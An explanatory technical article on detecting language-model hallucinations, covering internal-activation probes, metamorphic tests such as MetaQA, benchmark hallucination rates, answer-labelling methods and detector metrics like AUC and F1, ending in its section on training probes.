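# Detecting hallucinations with probes on a model's internals and with metamorphic tests of its answers

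## Hallucinations, model internals and levels of access

Hallucination detection is the task of finding hallucinations in the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the source the user supplied. A model can describe an invented court ruling as fluently and confidently as a real one, so a reader who does not already know the subject has very little evidence for telling them apart.

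Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* that looking up every claim in a database or with a search engine can be slow, leave gaps where no good database exists and raise privacy concerns. Researchers have therefore built detectors that need only the model itself. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally as it writes to predict whether a statement is a hallucination. Cross-Layer Attention Probing (CLAP) is a recent example. A metamorphic test, such as Yang and colleagues' MetaQA, rewords or negates a finished answer, asks the model to judge each version and counts the verdicts that contradict the answer.

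### False, or merely unsupported

Yang and colleagues sort hallucinations into three types. An input-conflicting hallucination goes against the user's instructions or the text the user wants processed, as when a translation adds a sentence. A context-conflicting one contradicts information from the user, typically in a long conversation where the model has lost track of the context. A fact-conflicting one contradicts established knowledge of the world. The important difference for a detector is that the facts of the world determine whether an answer has a fact-conflicting error, while the prompt determines whether it has either of the other two types.

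Suppose a user gives a model a company's annual report and asks for the founding year. The true year is 1978, but the report misprints it as 1987. If the model answers 1987, the answer matches the report but is false. A good detector of factual errors flags it, while a good detector of departures from the document does not. If the model answers 1978, from something it learned in training, the answer is true but unsupported by the report, so only the second detector flags it. The detectors measure different things, and someone who relies on one to catch both types of error will miss errors of the other type.

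MetaQA deals only with fact-conflicting errors, but much of the work on model internals concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. A model may fail to use the right document even when it is in the prompt, or may override it with what it learned in training. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, argue that treating all hallucinations as one problem has produced methods that work well in some settings, such as summaries, and poorly in others. They recommend that researchers target narrow, clearly defined kinds of error, which seems sensible because misquoting a contract and misremembering a date have little in common.

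Benchmarks differ in the same way. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall in which the model gets no documents or tools. It also runs Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark in which graders check every piece of work against the task's source documents. Work with a material hallucination earns no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

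### How often models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the recall benchmark in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics drawn from academic and industry sources. They designed it to measure both a model's knowledge and its ability to identify gaps in that knowledge. In the first results, published in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

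The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis took out those that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had already published, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The firm then computes what it calls the hallucination rate, with a formula it gives in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

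hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, where it could have said that it did not know.

The leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest effort setting. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra, which it replaced, although it also ranked second of all models for the number of facts it got right.

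The hallucination rate is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, which is a little under 5% of all questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm gave a net score of 48, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Combined with a hallucination rate of 50%, that score implies roughly 65% correct and 17% incorrect. Opus therefore answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many false answers.

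A model also doesn't need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Settings also affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's drops from 11% at high effort to 4% at medium. A developer can thus cut hallucinations considerably without a detector, by getting a model to decline more often. But several of the most capable models of late 2026 still answer wrongly about half the time when they do not have the right answer, and nothing in the text distinguishes those answers from correct ones.

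### Inside a transformer

The difference between them might lie in the model's internal computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text and compute probabilities for what comes next. A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as a short word, part of a long word or a punctuation mark. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model that researchers often use for this kind of work, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

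Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. In "The bridge closed because it was unsafe", attention can carry part of the vector for "bridge" to the position of "it". A layer has many attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weighting of the earlier tokens. The second step, a feed-forward network (usually called an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, in papers), transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers associate much of a model's stored knowledge with these feed-forward steps.

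Neither step replaces the token's vector; each adds something to it. Write h for the vector that enters a layer, A for attention and F for the feed-forward network. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes:

m = h + A(h)

h′ = m + F(m)

(A also draws on the vectors of the earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out.) The next layer does the same with h′. The running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that a given part of the model computes for a given token, so h, m and the output of a single attention head are all activations. Dubanowska and colleagues take activations from the residual stream at two points in each layer, just before attention (h) and just before the feed-forward network (m).

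Recording the hidden state of every token at each layer for a 100-token answer from Llama 2 7B yields 100 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, or about 13 million. Anyone who builds a probe has to decide which small part of these to keep.

The two jobs of a layer also show why the type of hallucination matters to a detector that uses the model's internals. ReDeEP, a detector that Dubanowska and colleagues re-examined, uses attention scores to estimate how much the model takes from the supplied document. It also measures how far the feed-forward steps shift the vector, to estimate how much comes from learned knowledge. Little attention to the document and a large shift together suggest a hallucination. This is reasonable for a summary, but the attention score can't be used when the prompt contains only a question, because there is no document to attend to.

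After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the most recent token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", each city name is one token, and the model gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. To produce a greedy answer, the software always picks the most likely next token, here Canberra. To produce a sampled answer, it picks at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick Sydney about three times in ten. Either way, it appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

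A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 this squares the probabilities, to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and after rescaling Canberra has 78%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 2%. As T approaches 0, the answer becomes greedy. Artificial Analysis tests ordinary models at temperature 0 and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, at 0.6 unless the developer recommends something else.

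A detector can sample several answers to the same question and compare them. If ten answers name three different cities, the model is probably unsure. Agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct, though, because a model that wrongly puts 95% probability on Sydney will repeat it nearly every time. Such consistent errors led Yang and colleagues to change the wording of the answer rather than just ask the question again.

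### Who can see what

Not everyone who uses a model can get at its activations. Researchers speak of three levels of access.

| Access | What it reveals | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and all its activations, as well as probabilities and text | The developer, and anyone who runs a model with published weights on their own machines |
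| Grey-box | The probabilities of output tokens, and the text | Customers of services that return these probabilities |
| Black-box | The text only | Everyone who can send the model a question |

The level of access describes the user's position, not the model. Google's engineers have white-box access to Gemini, but a hospital that rents Gemini over the internet does not. A hospital that runs Llama on its own servers has white-box access to Llama.

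Probes need white-box access. With grey-box access, a detector can use the model's uncertainty about each token. One measure of this is entropy, the sum of −p log p over all the candidate tokens, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. With logarithms to base 2, the 60–30–10 split between the three cities has an entropy of 1.30 bits, and a 98–1–1 split has 0.16. High entropy is only a hint of hallucination, because the probabilities can also be spread over several ways to begin a sentence that all lead to the same fact. Yang and colleagues add that closed models often do not expose token-level information.

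Black-box detectors use only text. They may compare an answer with a document, compare several sampled answers with one another, or ask the model whether its own answer is true. Metamorphic tests are black-box detectors. Their main advantage is that they work with any model that answers questions, but they require extra calls to the model.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors, whatever their level of access, give each answer a score, and a higher score means that a hallucination is more likely. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags any answer that scores at or above it. Suppose a crude detector gives only three different scores to a set of 100 answers, of which 20 are hallucinations and 80 are correct.

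| Score | Hallucinations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

With the threshold at 0.9, the detector flags 14 answers, and 10 of them are hallucinations. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, here 10/14, or 0.71. Recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags, 10/20, or 0.50. The false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, 4/80, or 5%.

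With its threshold lowered to 0.5, the same detector misses fewer hallucinations but raises more false alarms. It flags 36 answers and catches 16 of the 20 hallucinations, so recall rises to 0.80. The other 20 flagged answers are correct, so precision falls to 16/36, or 0.44, and the false positive rate rises to 25%.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

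F1 is 0.59 at the higher threshold and 0.57 at the lower. Although these scores are almost equal, one setting misses ten hallucinations and the other misses four. A law firm and a recipe site would choose different settings, because a missed hallucination can do more harm in legal work.

AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct answer, with a tie counting as half. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer. Each of the 10 hallucinations at 0.9 scores above 76 correct answers and ties with 4, which gives 78 points, or 780 for all 10. Each of the 6 at 0.5 scores above 60 and ties with 16, for 408 in all. Each of the 4 at 0.1 ties with 60, for 120 in all. The total is 1,308 out of 1,600, an AUC of 0.82. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

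F1 can make a bad detector look good when hallucinations are common. Dubanowska and colleagues ran ReDeEP on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. In one task, turning structured data into prose, the annotators had found hallucinations in about 86% of the answers from Llama 2 7B. ReDeEP scored an F1 of 0.77 there, but its AUC was 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.9.

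A detector with a high AUC can also have low precision when hallucinations are rare. Suppose the hypothetical detector, still at a threshold of 0.5, is run on 400 answers that include the same 20 hallucinations. It still detects 16 of them, but with a false positive rate of 25%, it now flags 95 of the 380 correct answers, so only 16 of its 111 flags, or 14%, are right. The AUC is still 0.82. A detector with acceptable precision on a model that guesses freely may therefore produce mostly false alarms on one that usually declines to answer.

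### Three meanings of "real time"

Developers like to describe detectors as working in real time, and the phrase covers three quite different arrangements.

In streaming detection, the detector scores each token as the model produces it. At 50 tokens a second, a model takes six seconds to write a 300-token answer. If a false date appears at token 40, a streaming detector can flag it after 0.8 seconds, and the software can stop the model or mark the words on the screen. Probes suit streaming detection because the activations for a token exist as soon as the model has processed it.

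However, a false positive rate that is excellent for scoring whole answers can be too high to be useful for scoring every token. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a fully correct 300-token answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower.

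Alternatively, the detector can wait for the complete answer and score it before the user sees anything. The software can then hold back a doubtful answer, add a warning or have the model try again, but the user waits longer. If the check takes two seconds, the user of the same model waits eight seconds for any text, instead of seeing the first words almost at once. A probe adds little to the wait, because the model has already done most of the computation. A metamorphic test such as MetaQA adds much more, because the model has to write new versions of the answer and then judge them. It also cannot work token by token, because it needs a finished statement to reword or negate.

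The remaining option is to check the answer after the user has read it, perhaps within seconds or overnight on a sample of the day's conversations. Vendors may still call this real-time monitoring if the results reach a dashboard quickly. The check can use slow and expensive methods. An operator can use the results to correct false answers or to find out how often a model goes wrong on a certain kind of question, but they come too late to help a user who has already acted on a false answer.

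## Labelling answers and choosing baselines

Probes learn from answers labelled right or wrong, and researchers need such labels to measure how well either a probe or a metamorphic test works. Researchers usually produce the labels in bulk. They have a model answer questions from a set such as TriviaQA, which includes a short reference answer for each question, and run a program that compares the model's answers with the references. Others search the web to check individual names and dates, or correct an existing set, as Yang and colleagues did for MetaQA. Errors in the labels distort the measured AUC of every detector the researchers then test.

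### Word overlap with a reference answer

The comparison that needs the least compute is ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores introduced in 2004 for grading summaries. The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference, and ROUGE-L combines the two as an F1. An answer that scores above a cut-off, commonly 0.3, counts as correct.

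*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how this goes wrong. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replies with a correct twelve-word sentence that ends in "1813". Only that word matches the reference answer, "1813", so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15, and the answer counts as a hallucination. Another model gives the length of a television season as "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the false answer counts as correct.

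The first kind of error is more common because the formula gives longer answers lower scores. With a one-word reference, an answer of n words that contains it scores 2/(n + 1). At a cut-off of 0.3, every answer of six words or more is therefore labelled wrong, even if it is correct.

The choice of cut-off is also fairly arbitrary. *Semantic Density* (2024), by Xin Qiu and Risto Miikkulainen, used 0.3, while several other studies used 0.5. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on 900 answers that a person had labelled. The best values were between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on which model wrote the answers.

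Even those did not work well. Valjakka and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who labelled the same 300 answers had a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. ROUGE-L had a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48, using the best cut-off for each model.

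### A language model as judge

The main alternative is to give another language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask it whether the answer is correct. This judge can match a full-sentence answer about Jane Austen to the reference "1813".

*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE, with a cut-off of 0.3, and a GPT-4o mini judge on 200 answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model. The questions came from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. Three volunteers marked each answer and agreed with a kappa of 0.799. The paper then measured how well each method found the answers that the volunteers considered wrong.

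| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |

These figures show that ROUGE has low precision but misses few hallucinations. The study's abstract is consistent with them, but the text accompanying the figures describes ROUGE as having high precision and missing many hallucinations. The figures all fit one set of counts, in which 70 of the 200 answers were wrong and each method caught 67 of them, but the judge also flagged 24 correct answers and ROUGE flagged 100. Labelling all 200 answers wrong would have given an F1 of 0.519, not far below ROUGE's 0.565.

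According to the study's appendix, the researchers deliberately picked the 200 answers from cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, rather than sampling at random. That can't be true of all 200, because the two methods must have flagged at least 64 of the same 70 wrong answers. But a sample rich in disagreements still makes labelling errors look more frequent than they are, because whenever two labellers disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the judge is better than ROUGE, but it doesn't reliably show how often either is wrong.

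A judge's performance depends heavily on its instructions. If the reference is "1813", for instance, an answer that also names the author adds a detail that is true but unsupported. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges a prompt that treated anything missing from the reference as a hallucination, and then one that told them to flag only contradictions and false specifics. GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.02–0.31 with the first prompt to 0.62–0.78 with the second, depending on which model's answers it was judging. With the first prompt, it flagged 297 of 300 answers by Mistral 7B, of which the human annotator considered 153 wrong. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed much less, from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76. Llama 3 8B, a small judge, flagged too few answers with the second prompt and missed 117 of those 153 wrong answers.

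Researchers also have to decide how to label a model's refusals to answer. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), which introduces a detector that works across several models, groups them with the correct answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, leaves them out. The choice greatly changes the measured hallucination rate of models that often decline to answer. Of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, Llama 3.1 8B declined 692 and answered 29.2% correctly after seeing five sample questions with short answers. Its hallucination rate is 71% if refusals count as hallucinations, 52% if they are grouped with correct answers, and 64% if they are left out. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how benchmarks define and label hallucinations, warns against comparing scores across benchmarks for reasons like this.

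Human labelling remains the standard, but it is slow and people don't fully agree either. A practical compromise is to have people label a few hundred answers and use those labels to test the judge before it labels the rest. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, a GPT-4 judge matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. Results like those for GPT-5.4 show why it is unwise to assume such close agreement without checking.

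### Uncertainty as a baseline

Researchers can use the labels to compare a new detector with simpler ones. If a probe or a metamorphic test does no better than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, there is little reason to use it.

Perplexity is one such measure. It needs only the probabilities that the model gave to the J tokens of its own answer:

perplexity = exp(−(1/J) × Σ log p)

A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 2.4. If the last probability were 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.2. Token entropy (section 1) also depends on the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not choose. Length-normalised entropy samples several answers and averages their log-probabilities per token, so that long answers don't look uncertain just because they are long.

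All three mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings, as a remedy. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three answers, with natural logarithms, is 0.94. The first two answers mean the same thing, so Paris has a total probability of 0.9, and the entropy over meanings is 0.33.

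To compute it, the software samples several answers, often ten, and sorts them into clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second, usually smaller, model decides. The software adds up the probabilities within each cluster c and computes:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) added a version of semantic entropy that counts the answers in each cluster instead of using the model's probabilities, so black-box users can compute it. If seven of ten answers name Paris and three name London, the cluster probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the entropy is 0.61. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the standard version had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering and 0.687 for a simple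 probe on the model's final hidden state.

Those results do not depend on ROUGE. *The Illusion of Progress* cites Farquhar and colleagues as precedent for the 0.3 cut-off, but Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge in their main experiments, because full-sentence answers always overlapped too little with the short references.

Semantic entropy can cluster answers too finely. In one case, it separated answers that dated the launch of a television service to "1998" from those that said 1 October 1998, and wrongly flagged a hallucination. More seriously, it detects only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change from one sample to the next, and misses errors that the model repeats every time.

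SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), a method designed for longer passages, shares this second weakness. It samples 20 more passages for the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original passage against every sample. In the most accurate variant, a language model is asked whether each sample supports the sentence. A yes scores 0, a no scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's hallucination score is the average, so 14 noes and 6 yeses give 0.7.

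The test passages had eight sentences on average, so checking one took about 160 calls for the judgements, plus those needed to generate the 20 extra passages. A variant that needs less compute uses a small model trained to detect contradictions, and it did almost as well. Using only four samples lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 1,908 sentences from biographies that GPT-3 had written. They reported the area under the precision–recall curve. On this measure, a random detector scores the share of hallucinated sentences in the data, which was 0.73. The best variant of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.93, and a baseline using the average log-probability of the tokens, which is equivalent to perplexity, scored 0.83. That is a solid improvement over a strong baseline, though most of the 0.93 is due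 to the high share of inaccurate sentences.

### The same detectors under two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much the labels matter for such results. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD (3,610 to 4,150 questions each). They ran six detectors on the answers and computed every AUC twice, once with ROUGE labels and once with the GPT-4o mini judge's labels. Three of the detectors are the uncertainty measures above. The other three use the model's hidden states. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states differ between sampled answers, while eRank and LogDet measure how spread out they are within one answer. The table below gives the figures for NQ-Open with no sample questions in the prompt. Its last row uses only the answer's length as the detector.

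| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
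| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

The abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity on Mistral, where the AUC falls from 0.852 to 0.584. The researchers divided the drop of 0.268 by the lower score. Divided by the original score, it is about 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing shrinks from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

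Some scores rise rather than fall with the judge's labels. For Llama, length-normalised entropy does better, and the score for semantic entropy on TriviaQA rises from 0.769 to 0.832. The best detector for both models also changes, from answer length with ROUGE labels to semantic entropy with the judge's labels.

Mistral often ignored the instruction to be brief, and ROUGE penalises long answers. ROUGE marked only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0%. The ROUGE labels therefore largely reflected answer length, and any detector whose score tracks length looked good. The researchers confirmed this by duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information. After four repetitions, the AUC measured with ROUGE labels on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Showing the models sample questions with short answers narrowed the gap between results under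 the two sets of labels for most detectors. For EigenScore on Llama, the average drop from ROUGE to judge labels shrank from 0.077 to 0.015.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why this kind of error is worse than ordinary noise. Suppose a share a of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, a share b of those labelled wrong are really correct, and these errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Then:

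measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

If a and b are both 10%, a detector with a true AUC of 0.80 appears to have an AUC of 0.74. The gap between AUC and 0.5 shrinks by the same proportion for every detector, so the best detector still ranks first. When the errors and the scores both depend on length, the formula no longer holds, and the ranking can be wrong.

Santilli and colleagues found this in practice when they compared eight uncertainty measures across four models, four datasets and seven labelling methods. Counting tokens or characters was competitive under many of the overlap-based labels but came last under language-model judges. The judges also agreed best with people on a sample of 450 answers, so the researchers recommend them. However, they warn that a model used both as the judge and in the detector may make the same mistakes in both roles. This is particularly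 relevant to metamorphic tests because MetaQA bases its score on a model's verdicts, so testing MetaQA requires labels from people or a different model.

### Length, and flagging everything

Wrong answers still tend to be longer under the judge's labels, so the link with length is not just an artefact of ROUGE. Length alone has an AUC of 0.62 to 0.63 on NQ-Open. With sample questions in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUC of 0.713 for Mistral across the three question sets. Semantic entropy, which needs the same samples and a clustering step, had 0.732. Its lead was larger on Llama, at 0.773 to 0.721. A new detector should at least beat answer length, which takes almost no extra computation.

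For detectors that report F1, there is an even simpler baseline, which *HalluScan* (2026) includes in its comparison: flag every answer. If a share p of the answers is wrong, flagging everything has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so:

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

That gives a baseline F1 of 0.18 when 10% of the answers are wrong, 0.67 when half are, and 0.84 for the biography sentences on which Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT. The baseline also depends on the labels. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, it is 0.96 with ROUGE labels and 0.76 with the judge's, so an F1 of 0.90 would be below the first baseline but well above the second. Flagging every answer doesn't help a detector's AUC, because a detector that gives every answer the same score ties on every pair and gets exactly 0.5.

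The way a benchmark is built can also reveal its labels. *PARALLAX* (2026) examines HaluEval and other sets in which the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. On HaluEval, a score based only on word similarity between the two texts, without access to the model, had an AUC of 0.98. A probe that does equally well there may have learned only how the hallucinated answers are phrased.

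### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in an idealised setting, a detector usually can't be built from true statements alone, without labelled mistakes. Using only true statements would be convenient because they exist in huge numbers, while labelling is expensive and error-prone.

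Their setting has a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements. One of them, K, is the actual world, but the detector isn't told which. The model is treated as the set G of all the statements it can produce, and it hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. At each step the detector receives one more statement from K, and every statement in K eventually appears. The detector can also check whether particular statements are in G before it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It has unlimited time and computing power.

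Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists if and only if the actual world, K, can be identified from true statements alone. If K can be identified, a detector can check the model's statements against it one by one. For the other direction, they take a working detector and run it on each possible world as if that world were the model. A world that lacks a true statement is ruled out once that statement appears, and the detector flags worlds that contain false statements. The first world on the list to survive both tests is K. Identifying a world this way is an old problem in learning theory, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it is possible only for a narrow class of lists of possible worlds.

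A lottery with infinitely many tickets shows what goes wrong. In world 1 only ticket 1 wins, in world 2 only tickets 1 and 2 win, and so on, and in one further world every ticket wins. The model's answer is that every ticket wins. An adversary keeps showing the detector "ticket 1 wins". This fits world 1, where the model's answer is false, so the detector must eventually flag a hallucination. The adversary then repeats "ticket 2 wins" until the detector flags a hallucination again, moves on to ticket 3, and continues in the same way. Over the whole sequence every ticket wins, so the model's answer was correct, but the detector flagged it infinitely many times.

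(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which world i consists of the multiples of i, and say that no detector exists for it. That is a mistake, though it does not affect the theorem. The smallest number shown so far will eventually be i, which identifies the world.)

Their second theorem shows that detection is possible for every list of worlds if the detector also receives false statements, labelled as false. The detector only has to wait for a statement labelled false that the model can produce. But the proof assumes that every statement eventually arrives with a label. It doesn't establish how many labels a detector needs, or whether one trained on history questions will work on medical ones, so it gives no guarantee for a probe trained on a few thousand examples.

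The negative theorem has similarly limited implications for semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and MetaQA, none of which learns from labelled mistakes. It concerns a verdict on everything a model can say, whereas these methods score one answer at a time. It also requires eventual certainty in every possible world, but a method with an AUC of 0.79 can be wrong quite often. Most importantly, these methods use information that the detector in the theorem doesn't have, such as the model's probabilities or how its answers vary between samples. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee based only on true text and the model's output. Someone who uses a label-free method still needs some labelled mistakes to find out how many it catches and where to set the threshold.

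The possibility result also assumes that all the labels are correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether it holds when some true statements are labelled false. This is the most common error in ROUGE labels and is also frequent in the judges' labels.

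## Training a probe on one layer or one attention head

A researcher with a set of labelled answers can train a basic probe on an ordinary computer. The main difficulty is choosing which of the model's activations to train it on.

### From labelled answers to a score

The usual procedure is:

1. Have the model answer a few thousand questions and save the answers.
2. Label each hallucination 1 and each correct answer 0.
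3. Run the model over each question and answer, and record the activation at one chosen token and layer.
4. Fit a logistic regression to most of these activations and their labels.
5. On held-out answers, pick the layer with the highest AUC and a threshold with a tolerable false positive rate. Then measure the AUC on a third group of answers that played no part in these choices.

Logistic regression computes:

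p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid turns w·h + b into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of a hallucination.

Suppose activations contained only three numbers, with w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.5. For an answer with h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), w·h is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5. Adding b gives 1.0, and p is 0.73. For a second answer with h = (−0.4, 0.6, 0.25), w·h is 0.1, adding b gives −0.4, and p is 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first answer.

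Training finds values of w and b that fit the labels. If the second answer is a hallucination, the error is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. A common rule multiplies the error by a fraction, then adds the result to b and the result times h to w. With a fraction of one half, w becomes (0.88, 0.68, 0.87), b becomes −0.20, and p for this answer rises to 0.52. The software repeats such corrections over all the training answers. A probe on Llama 2 7B has 4,096 weights instead of three, enough to fit chance patterns in a small data set, so standard software also penalises large weights.

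*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge to their training data, still tries a range of layers and keeps the one with the highest AUC on held-out data.

The threshold also needs to be chosen on held-out data. SAPLMA, one of the first probes of this kind, is an example. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained it on 6,084 short statements about cities, animals, companies and other topics, then tested it on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. SAPLMA's score is the probability that a statement is true, so here a low score points to a hallucination. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified about 70% of the sentences as true, although only 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold. For the best layer, the chosen threshold averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining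 sentences was 71%, compared with 64% on the full set at 0.5.

### Which token

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with "It is Sydney, a large port city." A probe could use the model's activations at the last token of the question, the token "Sydney" or the last token of the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared these positions in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, choosing the best layer for each on validation data. The table gives some of their AUCs for linear probes on two instruction-tuned models.

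| Token | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| End of answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

A probe applied at the end of the question can give a warning before the model has written anything, so the software can look up the answer or decline. However, the activation there is the same whichever answer the model then produces, so if one sampled answer is Canberra and another is Sydney, both get the same score. The probe estimates how likely the model is to get the question right, not whether a particular answer is right.

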